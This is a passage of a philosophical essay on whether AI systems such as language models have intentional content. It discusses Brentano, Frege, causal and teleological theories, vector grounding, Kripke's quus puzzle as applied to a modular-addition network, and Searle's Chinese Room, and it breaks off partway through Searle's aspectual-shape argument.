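# Can AI systems have intentional content? Naturalistic and Fregean accounts of intentionality

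## What it means for a state to be about something

Intentionality is the property of being about something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out in *Intentionality* that beliefs can be about icebergs, but icebergs aren't about anything. Words, maps and films can also be about things. Philosophers disagree over where intentionality comes from, and AI systems raise a new kind of case. Suppose someone asks an AI system which planet people call the morning star, and the system prints "The morning star is Venus".

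That answer raises four questions. Do the printed words mean anything? Do the internal states that led to the words have content, so that something inside the machine represents Venus? Does the system understand the answer? And is the system conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be it?

People often infer one of these from another, and that inference needs an argument. An almanac may contain the same sentence with the same meaning, though nobody thinks the almanac understands it. John Searle devised his Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese purely by following rules, to show that correct answers don't require understanding. Whether internal content can exist without consciousness is more contentious. One school holds that all content comes from consciousness, so its members would have to decide whether the system is conscious before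 they could say whether its states represent Venus. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, treat linguistic meaning, internal representation, belief-like attitudes and consciousness separately. They trace much of the polarisation over AI to assumptions about meaning and representation that researchers leave unstated. Two people with different assumptions can accept all the same measurements of a system and still disagree about whether its sentences mean anything.

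The content of a state or sentence is what it represents, in this case that the morning star is Venus. Its intentional object is the thing it is about, the planet. The vehicle is the physical item that carries the content, here the row of characters on the screen or, if the machine's internal states have content, some pattern of numbers in its memory. The same content can have many vehicles, since someone could also write the sentence in chalk or speak it aloud. States or sentences can also be about the same things but differ in content. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, illustrates this with an example from W. V. Quine. Every creature with a heart has kidneys and vice versa, so "has a heart" and "has kidneys" are true of exactly the same animals, but saying that Dolly the sheep has a heart is not the same as saying that she has kidneys.

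Intentionality is easily confused with intention, but intentions are just one kind of state that has it. An intention to post a letter has intentionality because it is about posting a letter, and beliefs, fears and memories have it because they are about things too.

### Brentano's thesis and the puzzles behind it

Modern discussion starts with Franz Brentano, who revived the medieval term "intentional" in his *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). He wanted to separate the subject matter of psychology from that of physics, and his criterion was that every mental phenomenon has an object. For example, a person who loves must love something, and a judgment must affirm or deny something. "No physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it", he wrote.

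Brentano called this feature "intentional inexistence", a phrase that has misled many readers. Crane explains in *Brentano on intentionality* that the "in" means "within", so the phrase says that the object exists in the mental act. In 1874 Brentano was concerned with appearances such as colours and sounds, not with thoughts of unreal things, and he did not distinguish an act's object from its content. By 1911 he had changed his mind and held that a person who thinks of something must exist but the thing thought of need not. Thinking of something is therefore at best "quasi-relational", meaning that it is like a relation.

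Philosophers today use "Brentano's thesis" to mean that all mental states, and only mental states, have intentionality, a simpler claim than anything in the 1874 text. Pains and moods are possible counterexamples to the claim that all mental states have it. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (1998), Crane replies that two pains might feel exactly alike except that one is in the left hand and the other in the right, which looks like a difference in what they are directed at. He concedes that this doesn't seem to account for the nagging quality of a toothache. The claim that only mental states have intentionality faces a more obvious problem, since a map of a city is about that city but is not a mental state.

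Aboutness would be puzzling even if the thesis were false. One reason, contained in Brentano's 1911 remark, is that a mental state can be about something that does not exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if there is a Caesar, but people can admire Sherlock Holmes, and some have believed in Poseidon. Dennett and Haugeland show that the object of that belief cannot be the idea of Poseidon in the believer's head. Sceptics accept that this idea exists, yet they do not believe in Poseidon. Similarly, someone who wants a two-ton diamond already has the idea of one, but not the diamond they want.

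*Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (The Brains Blog, 2023) distinguishes error from non-existence. If the system had printed "The morning star is Mars", its answer would have been wrong even though both planets exist. In one sense smoke means fire, but it cannot mean fire falsely, because there is no smoke without fire. Beliefs and sentences can be false, so an account of their content must allow for error.

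If Jacques Chirac kicked Lionel Jospin, and Jospin was the prime minister, then Chirac kicked the prime minister, whatever anyone thought about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* contrasts this with the case of Ava, who believes that Hesperus is shining but does not believe that Phosphorus is shining, because she doesn't know that both are names for Venus. The Greeks called the planet Hesperus as the evening star and Phosphorus as the morning star. Replacing "Hesperus" with "Phosphorus" turns a true report of Ava's belief into a false one. To explain such cases, Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's reference, the thing it stands for, from its sense, the way it presents that thing.

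Philosophers call a context in which such swaps can fail "intensional", with an s. In the 1950s Roderick Chisholm tried to use this failure, along with some related logical features, as a test for intentionality. For some decades analytic philosophers read the test back into Brentano, though he had been writing about mental phenomena rather than language. The test is unreliable in both directions. A blue line on a map represents the same river whichever name one uses for the river, so the line is about something even though the swap succeeds. Swaps can also fail in sentences about causes and laws of nature, even when the things those sentences describe are not about anything. Failure of swapping is better treated as a common symptom of intentionality than as its definition.

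### Original and derived intentionality

Maps and words need not refute Brentano's thesis if their aboutness comes from minds. Speaks has a street map of South Bend, Indiana, on which a curving blue stripe stands for the St. Joseph River. He also believes that the weather there is dreary. The stripe is about the river because a mapmaker drew it to represent the river and readers interpret it that way; under another convention, the same stripe could have stood for a railway. What the belief is about does not seem to depend on anyone's interpretation. The stripe therefore has derived intentionality, which comes from the minds that made and use the map, while most people would say the belief has original intentionality, which it has in its own right. Brentano's claim that only mental states have intentionality is then defensible if it means that only mental states have original intentionality.

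Anyone who defends the thesis in this way must explain how language borrows its intentionality from minds. The best-known attempt, which began with Paul Grice, has two steps. First, what a speaker means by an utterance depends on the belief the speaker intends hearers to form by recognising that intention. Second, what a word means in a community depends on what speakers there mean, or would mean, by using it. Critics object that people also use language in private thought, with no audience to influence. Still, there is wide, though not universal, agreement that some explanation of language in terms of minds will work.

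Almost everyone can accept that the printed sentence about Venus has at least derived intentionality, since almanacs have that. Dennett and Haugeland imagine loading an encyclopedia into a computer and adding a question-answering program. Naive users might think they were communicating with somebody, but on the usual view the machine is still a tool, and its answers have only the aboutness that its makers and users give it. Crane notes in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy that if a computer turned out to have original intentionality, it would be natural to say that it had a mind.

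Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, does not accept the distinction between original and derived intentionality. He says the encyclopedia story is a persuasive theme but "not really an argument", and he denies that human beings have any underived intentionality either. He lists Searle, Jerry Fodor, Fred Dretske and Saul Kripke among his opponents, and Ruth Millikan, Donald Davidson and Quine among his allies. Fodor and Dretske wanted a scientific account of the mind as much as Dennett did, but they thought it would have to explain original intentionality, which he thought did not exist.

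### How a language model works

The system in the example is a language model. Unlike with the computerised encyclopedia, nobody stored the answer in it as an entry. A language model is an artificial neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections with adjustable numerical weights. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report that GPT-4 receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics". Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which each layer of the network revises based on the surrounding tokens, so that "star" after "morning" gets a different vector from "star" after "film". The network then uses the revised vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token, P(token i | token 1, …, token i−1). In training, the weights start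 out random. The network predicts the next token in a passage of real text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap between the prediction and the actual next token, and the process repeats across what are often trillions of words. To produce an answer, the trained model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text.

After this first phase, the system continues documents plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further on sample conversations and feedback. In the common method, people rank responses for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Developers train a second model to predict these rankings, then adjust the language model's weights so that its responses score higher. They also train the most advanced models to write out intermediate steps before answering. Many models can process images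 as well as text, and developers build them into agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps using search engines, databases and other software. An agent asked about the morning star could look it up or examine a photograph of the dawn sky.

This description does not settle whether the model represents or understands anything. It supplies candidate vehicles, above all the vectors, but leaves open whether any of them has content. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that a model cannot represent or understand anything because it only predicts tokens. Their earlier primer compares this inference to arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings.

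### What naturalism demands

To decide whether AI systems can have intentional content, we need to know what gives any vehicle its content. Philosophers associate Brentano with the claim that original intentionality can't be explained in other terms. Quine thought that we must then either keep talk of beliefs and meanings and give up physicalism, the view that the world is wholly physical, or keep physicalism and treat such talk as baseless. Some philosophers have taken the second option and denied that there are beliefs. Naturalists about intentionality reject both options. As Fodor put it, if aboutness is real, it must really be something else. Naturalists hold that facts of the kind the natural sciences describe can explain aboutness, much as facts about molecules explain heat.

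Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, says that a naturalist must at least provide a true statement of the form "R represents S if and only if C", where C contains no intentional or semantic terms. The claim that a state represents Venus if and only if its owner uses it to refer to Venus may well be true, but it breaks this rule because referring is itself a case of aboutness. The condition "Venus reliably causes the state" is allowed because it contains no such terms.

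A naturalistic account of representation must do more than avoid semantic notions. Resemblance is not obviously a semantic notion, but the old idea that thoughts represent things by resembling them still fails. Fodor points out that resemblance is symmetric and representation is not, since a sitter resembles their portrait without representing it. Resemblance also cannot distinguish some thoughts that differ in content. In Ludwig Wittgenstein's example, a picture of a man walking up a hill looks just like a picture of a man walking backwards down it, yet a thought about one is not a thought about the other. A naturalistic account has to sort such cases correctly, allow for error and for thoughts of things that do not exist, and make sense of Ava's two attitudes to one planet. The Brains Blog adds that it must explain how content can make a causal difference to what someone does, and how anything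 comes to have original content at all.

Naturalistic accounts divide into three views. Tracking theorists explain intentionality in terms of causes, information, and biological or learned function. Phenomenal intentionality theorists explain it in terms of conscious experience, which they hold either constitutes all intentionality or grounds it at least in part. Interpretivists hold that a state has the content a suitable interpreter would assign to it. The phenomenal view fits the naturalist label least well. In *Naturalizing intentionality*, Mendelovici and Bourget note that tracking theorists explicitly aim to naturalize intentionality and phenomenal theorists do not, though they suggest that naturalistic considerations may still favour phenomenal theories. Whether the phenomenal view counts as naturalistic depends largely on whether one counts experience itself as part of the natural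 world, and one can do so without knowing how brains give rise to it.

Frege came to the subject from logic. He wanted to know what kind of thing can be true or false and can be shared by two people who accept the same theorem. He argued that it could not be private to either of them, so he distinguished what he called thoughts from ideas, the images and impressions that each person has alone. If he was right, a complete account of the states of a brain or a machine would not explain what thoughts are, though it might help explain how anyone comes to think one.

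## Content from causes, functions and training

Tracking theories start from links between a state and the world that hold whether or not anyone is conscious of them. For instance, some nerve cells in the visual cortex fire when there is an edge in the scene. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, hold that these cells represent edges, though the cells don't understand what an edge is. Without mentioning consciousness, vision scientists use such representations to explain what animals do and also where they go wrong, since a cell may fire when there is no edge. The best argument for tracking theories is that a successful science already assigns content on the basis of causes and functions, without the semantic terms that Fodor wanted to keep out of the definition. If such conditions are enough for content in a brain, it is hard to see why they would not be enough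 in a machine.

The main difficulty is explaining error. A frog will snap at a small lead pellet flicked past it, just as it snaps at a fly. Most people would like to say that the frog mistook the pellet for a fly. But if a state represents whatever causes it, the frog's visual state represents flies or pellets, since both cause it in the same way, and the frog was right both times. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a long "or" list of everything that can cause the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes that for some states the list would include blows to the head.

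### How a frog can be mistaken

Dretske explained content in terms of information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) gives his definition, on which a state carries the information that p if and only if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability of p is 1. By this definition no state can carry false information, so Dretske could not equate content with information. He held that a state represents what it carried information about at the end of the period in which the creature learned to use it. If only flies set off a frog's state during that period, the state represents flies, and a later response to a pellet is a mistake. Fodor objected that a pellet would have set off the state during the learning period too, if anyone had thrown one, so even then the state guaranteed only that there was a fly or a pellet. It is also unclear when learning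 ends, and a frog may not need to learn this response.

Fodor published his own answer, which he called asymmetric dependence, in 1987 and refined it in 1990. Zebras cause thoughts of zebras, and so do cleverly painted mules. But painted mules would not cause these thoughts if zebras didn't, whereas zebras would still cause them even if people became good at spotting painted mules. On this account, a concept C represents O when there is a lawful link from O to C and every other link to C depends on that one, but not the other way round.

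Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory can explain why someone who takes a painted mule for a zebra is mistaken, but it has more trouble with the frog. Flies and pellets both set off the frog's visual state only because they are small, dark and moving, so their links to the state depend on the link from small dark moving things. The state then represents small dark moving things, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. Fodor was willing to accept this result. Critics also ask why one link should depend on another. The natural explanation is that people mistake painted mules for zebras, but that explanation uses the notion of content that Fodor set out to explain.

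Millikan asked what a state is for. On the account of function that she and others developed, hearts have the function of pumping blood because doing so helped past hearts' owners survive and reproduce, which explains why there are hearts today. A stopped heart still has this function but fails to perform it, and a false representation fails in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that the norms involved are descriptive. They concern what past hearts or states did and imply nothing about what anyone ought to do.

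On this account, a state can even be wrong most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of prey that often react to predators that are not there, because a false alarm does little harm and a missed predator may kill the animal. Dretske's definition has trouble with such a state, since the probability of a predator, given the state, is far below 1.

To work out what the frog's state represents, Millikan looked at the mechanisms that use it. The frog's tongue and stomach did their job in the past only when there was food in front of the frog, so on her account the state represents food, and a frog that swallows a pellet is mistaken. Karen Neander, who also based content on function, looked at the mechanism that produces the state. She held that a toad's visual system evolved to respond to small, dark, moving things, and that this is what its states represent. In her view, the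 visual system of a toad that snaps at a pellet has worked perfectly. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* criticises Millikan's solution and defends a different one, while Karl Bergman finds that the discussion has produced no consensus. Bergman suggests that some representations may be indeterminate, much as vague words are, and that this need not undermine theories based on function.

### Grounding symbols and vectors

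In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a similar problem about computers. Someone who knew no other language and tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would be led from one string of characters to another, never to the things they refer to. Harnad thought that the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols according to their shapes, were in the same position. He called the problem of how such symbols could refer to anything in the world without depending on the people who interpret them the symbol grounding problem.

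Language models compute with vectors, whose values reflect how people use words, rather than with arbitrary symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this makes no difference by itself. Their vector grounding problem asks, in nearly the same terms, how vectors that a network manipulates solely according to their numerical values can come to refer to things in the world, and not just relate to other vectors, without borrowing meaning from an interpreter. They illustrate it with a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. A superintelligent octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers both. It has never seen a coconut, and most people feel that its messages about coconuts mean something only to the castaways.

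Researchers use the word "grounding" for connecting a representation to at least five things: something in the world, sensory representations, other words, the common ground between two speakers, and a store of facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only the connection to the world, which they call referential grounding, bears on the problem. Harnad wanted to ground symbols in sensory representations, but that only connects some representations to others, which also need grounding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with them on this point but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

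Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that referential grounding requires an internal state to carry information about something in the world and to have the function of carrying it. A model trained only on text can carry information about coconuts indirectly, through the people who encountered them and wrote about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare the model to someone who has only heard about enriched uranium and can still think about it. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a causal theory has to allow for indirect links. A barometer reading represents a coming storm although the storm does not cause the reading, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Almost any state has such links, which is why Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the information condition easy to meet and the function condition hard.

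### What training selects for

Training looks much like natural selection, since weights that reduce error persist, and one can ask what a particular arrangement of weights did that explains why it persisted. Unlike mutations, the adjustments in training are not random, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why that should matter to a theory of function.

A critic can accept this and still object that the algorithm rewarded only next-token prediction. The states inside the model would then have the function of tracking text, and the state that helps it to complete "The morning star is" would be about the word "Venus", not the planet. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a means to predicting text, as some grasp of physics would help in predicting a physics textbook. The reply has some force because biological functions work the same way. Natural selection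 favours reproduction, but the heart still has the function of pumping blood. However, the reply shows only that training could select for states that track the world.

Feedback training supports a more direct reply, because people rank a model's responses partly by whether they are true. Whether "The morning star is Venus" is true depends on astronomical facts, not on patterns in text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if training preserves an internal state because it helps the model give true answers, the state has the function of tracking the facts that make those answers true. On this view, a model that prints "The morning star is Mars" has misrepresented something, as well as printing an unlikely word.

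But raters reward answers they believe are true. If they shared a false belief about Venus, training would favour the false answer. So one could equally say that the function of these states is to track what raters will approve of, and approval is related to truth roughly as black dots are to food. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a state can keep its function even if it often fails to perform it, but this doesn't settle which of the two functions the state has. The gap between reward and truth is narrower when a program does the scoring, for example by checking a sum or running code.

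Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may be enough by itself in some domains. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a network with limited capacity can often predict better by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of past moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a probe, a separate classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to identify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

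A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the information, because the probe might have computed the board itself from a list of moves encoded in the activity. To test this, researchers altered the activity so that it encoded a different piece on one of the squares, and the network went on to predict moves that fitted the altered board. This is good evidence that the network uses a representation of the board to predict moves. How far this finding extends to language is less clear, because Othello has a fixed set of pieces and strict rules, unlike most of what people write about.

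Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against five conditions that various philosophers have placed on representation. Internal states should carry information, affect behaviour, take part in sensible patterns of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from some kind of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein find evidence for each. For example, Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activity of Llama-2, a text-only model. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 the numerical codes for some colour words, and it could work out codes for others, including colours quite unlike the examples. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations of the world, but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires.

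In the version of their paper published in 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein also report contrary evidence. Some researchers think that Othello-GPT chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. Goldstein and Levinstein also acknowledge that a robot vacuum cleaner may partly satisfy some of their conditions, though language models satisfy them to a much higher degree. Representation in this sense is therefore a modest achievement. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that they are not attributing understanding or consciousness to language models, so the fact that a thermometer tracks temperature without understanding it is no objection to their view.

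Basing content on history also has odd consequences. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained one exactly. The two would give the same answers to every question, but the untrained model's states would represent nothing, because no process selected them for anything. Anyone who wants content to explain behaviour will find this hard to accept. Even a little further training would start to give those states functions. For similar reasons, putting a finished language model in charge of a robot does not ground its states any better unless the robot's successes and failures feed back into training. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept both results.

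### Rabbits and quus

Even if training gives a model's states functions that involve the world, it may still be unclear which contents those states have. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a later post on the Brains Blog, raise the possibility that a model's contents are "alien", because features that are useful for predicting text or earning rewards need not match any human concept. The philosopher Frances Egan, commenting on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, says more generally that no theory based on information or function is enough to pick out the fine-grained, determinate content that people assume mental representations have.

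Quine gave the best-known example in 1960. A linguist visits people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the speaker might mean "undetached rabbit parts", which are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing would not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could point at an ear and then a foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the linguist would first have to translate "is the same as", and if the speaker's phrase for this actually means "belongs to the same animal as", a speaker talking about parts will also say yes.

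Tracking theories have the same difficulty. If a state guarantees that a rabbit is present, it also guarantees that undetached rabbit parts are present. Fodor's test doesn't help, since nobody can break the link from rabbits without also breaking the link from their parts. Nor does Millikan's, because every fox that benefited from detecting a rabbit also benefited from detecting its parts. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such worries are misguided if theories of content are scientific theories that explain behaviour. A biologist explaining how foxes hunt can ignore the difference between rabbits and their parts, but someone who wants to know what a person believes, or what a language model's sentence means, may not be able to.

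Kripke's example, from his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, concerns arithmetic. Define a function called quus as follows:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 plus 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that they have always meant quus by "plus", so they should have answered 5. All their past answers fit both addition and quus. They may remember learning a rule, such as counting out two heaps and then counting the total, but the sceptic can ask whether they ever meant counting by "count".

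Kripke rejected the obvious reply, that the person was always disposed to say 125, for two reasons. Dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime, while addition covers all numbers. People are also disposed to make mistakes, and we can't classify an answer as a mistake without already knowing which function the person meant. He thought the same problems arise for machines. A real calculator has a limited range and can break down, and whether an output is a breakdown depends on what its designer meant it to compute.

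### A network that adds modulo 113

Kripke's sceptic asks for a fact that makes it true that someone means addition by "plus". Such a fact would be difficult to find in a person, but researchers can inspect every part of a small neural network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 68 + 57 gives 12, because 125 is 12 more than 113. The network takes two numbers from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. They trained it on 30% of these and tested it on the rest.

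The network soon learned a function that matched addition on all the training sums but often gave different answers on the others. At that stage it was a real case of what the sceptic imagines. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It turns each number into positions on several circles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give the position of a point that has moved a steps round a circle, each step covering k/113 of a full turn. It does the same for b and combines the two using a rule from school trigonometry:

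cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A matching rule gives sin(w(a + b)), so the network now has the position for a + b. It turns this position into an answer by giving each candidate c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. This also works for sums above 112, because 125 steps end at the same point as 12.

One circle would not be reliable enough. With k = 14, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is just one short of a full turn. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves all peak together only at the right answer. With k = 35, for example, the same wrong answer scores about −0.99.

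The evidence for this account is unusually strong. The five waves explain 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and when Nanda and colleagues replaced the real scores with a sum of the five waves, the error on unseen sums fell. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Measurements during training showed that the circular method developed gradually alongside the memorised answers. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then removed them.

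This rules out the possibility that the network is looking up stored answers or computing quus, which would give 5 for about three quarters of the 12,769 sums, including many in the training data. A sceptic could instead invent a function that agrees with addition on the training sums and gives 5 for the rest, but the network's answers to unseen sums refute that too. Kripke relied on there always being sums that nobody has done, but here every sum has been done. The five waves also leave little room for a hidden exception.

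The sceptic can still ask what the network's numbers stand for. If we read each one as its double, modulo 113, then 68 stands for 23, 57 stands for 1 and the answer 12 stands for 24, and 23 + 1 is 24. This works for every sum and with any multiplier from 1 to 112, so there are 112 ways of assigning numbers to the inputs and outputs that make the network add correctly. Nothing in the algorithm singles out the usual assignment, because each reassignment only exchanges one set of frequencies for another. Nothing in the training does either, since the network would have received the same scores on every reading. Millière and Buckner describe the algorithm as representing numbers as rotations and combining the rotations, but a sceptic may even say that it represents only rotations and not numbers. The numeral 12 stands for twelve here because the researchers use it that way, which is derived intentionality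 of the kind that maps have.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) makes a related point about networks that multiply modulo a prime p. Earlier researchers had analysed such networks with a mathematical tool suited to addition, and had found a dense mixture of frequencies that was hard to interpret. With a tool suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies appear, and they show that the network multiplies by adding exponents. This method works because every number from 1 to p − 1 is a power of some fixed number modulo p. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Such a network is both adding and multiplying, as someone with a slide rule is. The analyst's choice of tool affects which description is easy to see, but the choice is not arbitrary, because one tool reveals a far simpler pattern.

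Suppose a faulty chip makes the addition network answer 5 to 68 + 57. The network's mechanism explains what it normally does, but that alone does not make 5 an error. A follower of Millikan can appeal to training, which preserved the circular mechanism because it gave the right sums. The sceptic will reply that training scored only 30% of the sums, so if 68 + 57 was not among them, nothing in the network's history penalised the answer 5. I think the follower of Millikan has the better case, because the history explains why the network has an adding mechanism at all, and the faulty answer departs from what that mechanism does. But this assumes that a mechanism's function extends to cases that never arose during selection, which Kripke's sceptic refuses to grant.

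### Addition in language models

Nanda's network only does addition, but *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports a similar method in three mid-sized language models, which learned it from general text. These models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, a curve that goes round several circles while also moving forward along a line. Decimal notation is similar in that the last digit repeats every ten numbers and the last two digits every hundred. The models could add using only the line, but preliminary results for one of them, GPT-J, suggest that noise would make adding this way considerably less accurate. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks trained with different settings learned different circuits for the same task, modular addition. A state's content evidently can't just be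 the mechanism that computes with it, because then networks with different circuits could never represent the same sum.

The sceptic's case is somewhat stronger for language models than for the small network. Numerals in text have no upper limit, so there are always sums that a model has never seen, and models get some of them wrong. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) argues on these grounds that past use may explain why a model behaves correctly on cases close to its training data, but cannot justify the claim that "plus" keeps the same meaning in all cases beyond it. Finding a circuit for small sums does not settle what the model would count as the right answer for two-hundred-digit numbers.

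However, the doubling trick is much harder to apply to a language model. The numeral 8 also occurs in its training text in sentences about spiders' legs, which would be false if 8 stood for sixteen. To compensate, the sceptic would have to reinterpret "legs" or "spiders", just as Quine's linguist had to reinterpret "is the same as", and then reinterpret everything connected with those words. The more a system's states are connected with one another and with the world, the more a deviant reading has to change. This makes deviant readings less natural, though Quine would say it never eliminates them.

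These problems arise for people too. Quine and Kripke were writing about people, whose past use of "plus" is as finite as any model's training data. Anyone who thinks that people mean plus and not quus needs to explain what makes the difference, and can then ask whether AI systems have it too. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) follows Kripke's Wittgenstein in appealing to a shared practice in which people correct and justify one another's answers, and denies that a machine follows the rule of addition merely by producing the right sums. Other philosophers think that only conscious experience can make a thought about rabbits differ from a thought about rabbit parts.

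## Content from consciousness

If only experience can make a thought about rabbits differ from a thought about rabbit parts, a system without experience has no thoughts about either. John Searle defended a view of this kind with two arguments. In 1980 he famously argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. About ten years later he argued that a state can be about something only if it is conscious or could become conscious.

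### The Chinese Room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) uses the example of a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers can tell that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could also answer such questions, because it held information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI thought that the program literally understood the stories.

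Searle imagined doing the program's job himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. The rules identify characters only by their shapes and tell him which ones to hand out in response to which others. Unknown to him, the people outside regard one batch as a story, another as questions about it, and the characters he hands out as answers. The answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that it wouldn't understand the story either.

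In 1984 he gave a more general argument with three premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out:

1. Programs are purely formal. They operate on symbols according to their shapes, or syntax.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.

It follows that no program is enough by itself to produce a mind. The Room supports the third premise. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does. He said that whether other materials could do what the brain does was an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis needs chlorophyll. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives a 1990 version in which he added the premise that brains cause minds, and inferred that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal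 to a brain's. Critics have complained that he didn't specify these powers.

The most common objection is the systems reply. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stored characters and his scratch paper, and perhaps the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and the characters, do all the work in his head and leave the room. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger meant.

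This answer assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person doesn't. Jack Copeland rejects the assumption because parts of our brains solve the equations we need for catching cricket balls. David Cole adds that if someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers would not be Searle's. If anyone understood the questions, it would be a second person, whose beliefs and memories came from the program. The man's ignorance therefore doesn't settle the matter, but neither objection shows that a second person exists. As Searle said, the only evidence for one is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough to show understanding.

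Other critics object that although a program by itself is purely syntactic, a computer running it is a physical system with causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports David Chalmers's parody of the argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

The robot reply comes closest to the tracking theories. According to this reply, a computer shut in a room doesn't understand Chinese, but one placed in a robot with a camera and limbs would, because its symbols would have causal links to real objects such as hamburgers. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. Fodor replied that a causal link running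 through a man with a rule book is the wrong kind, and that Searle's example doesn't rule out other kinds.

Searle also observed that the robot reply gives up the claim that manipulating symbols is enough for a mind, but tracking theorists don't need that claim. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, if the rule book came from training like a language model's, the states the book describes could represent hamburgers whether or not the man in the room knew it. The Chinese Room argument can refute this only if symbols must mean something to someone to have any meaning, which is a claim about consciousness.

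By 2010 Searle was describing the Chinese Room as showing that running a program is not sufficient for consciousness or intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument does not directly support this shift from understanding to consciousness. Searle relied on a separate argument to connect content with consciousness.

### Aspectual shape and the connection principle

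Ava, who believes that Hesperus is shining but not that Phosphorus is, thinks of Venus as the evening star and not as the morning star. Searle called the particular way in which a mental state represents its object its aspectual shape. Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, reconstructs the argument that Searle built on this idea. Slightly simplified and applied to Ava, it runs as follows:

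1. Unconscious beliefs really are intentional states, since they explain what people do.
2. Every intentional state has an aspectual shape.
3. So Ava's belief about Hesperus has an aspectual shape even when she is fast asleep.
4. While the belief is unconscious, it is nothing more than a state of her brain, and nothing about neurons makes it a belief about Venus as the evening star.
5. So the belief must get its aspectual shape from something else.
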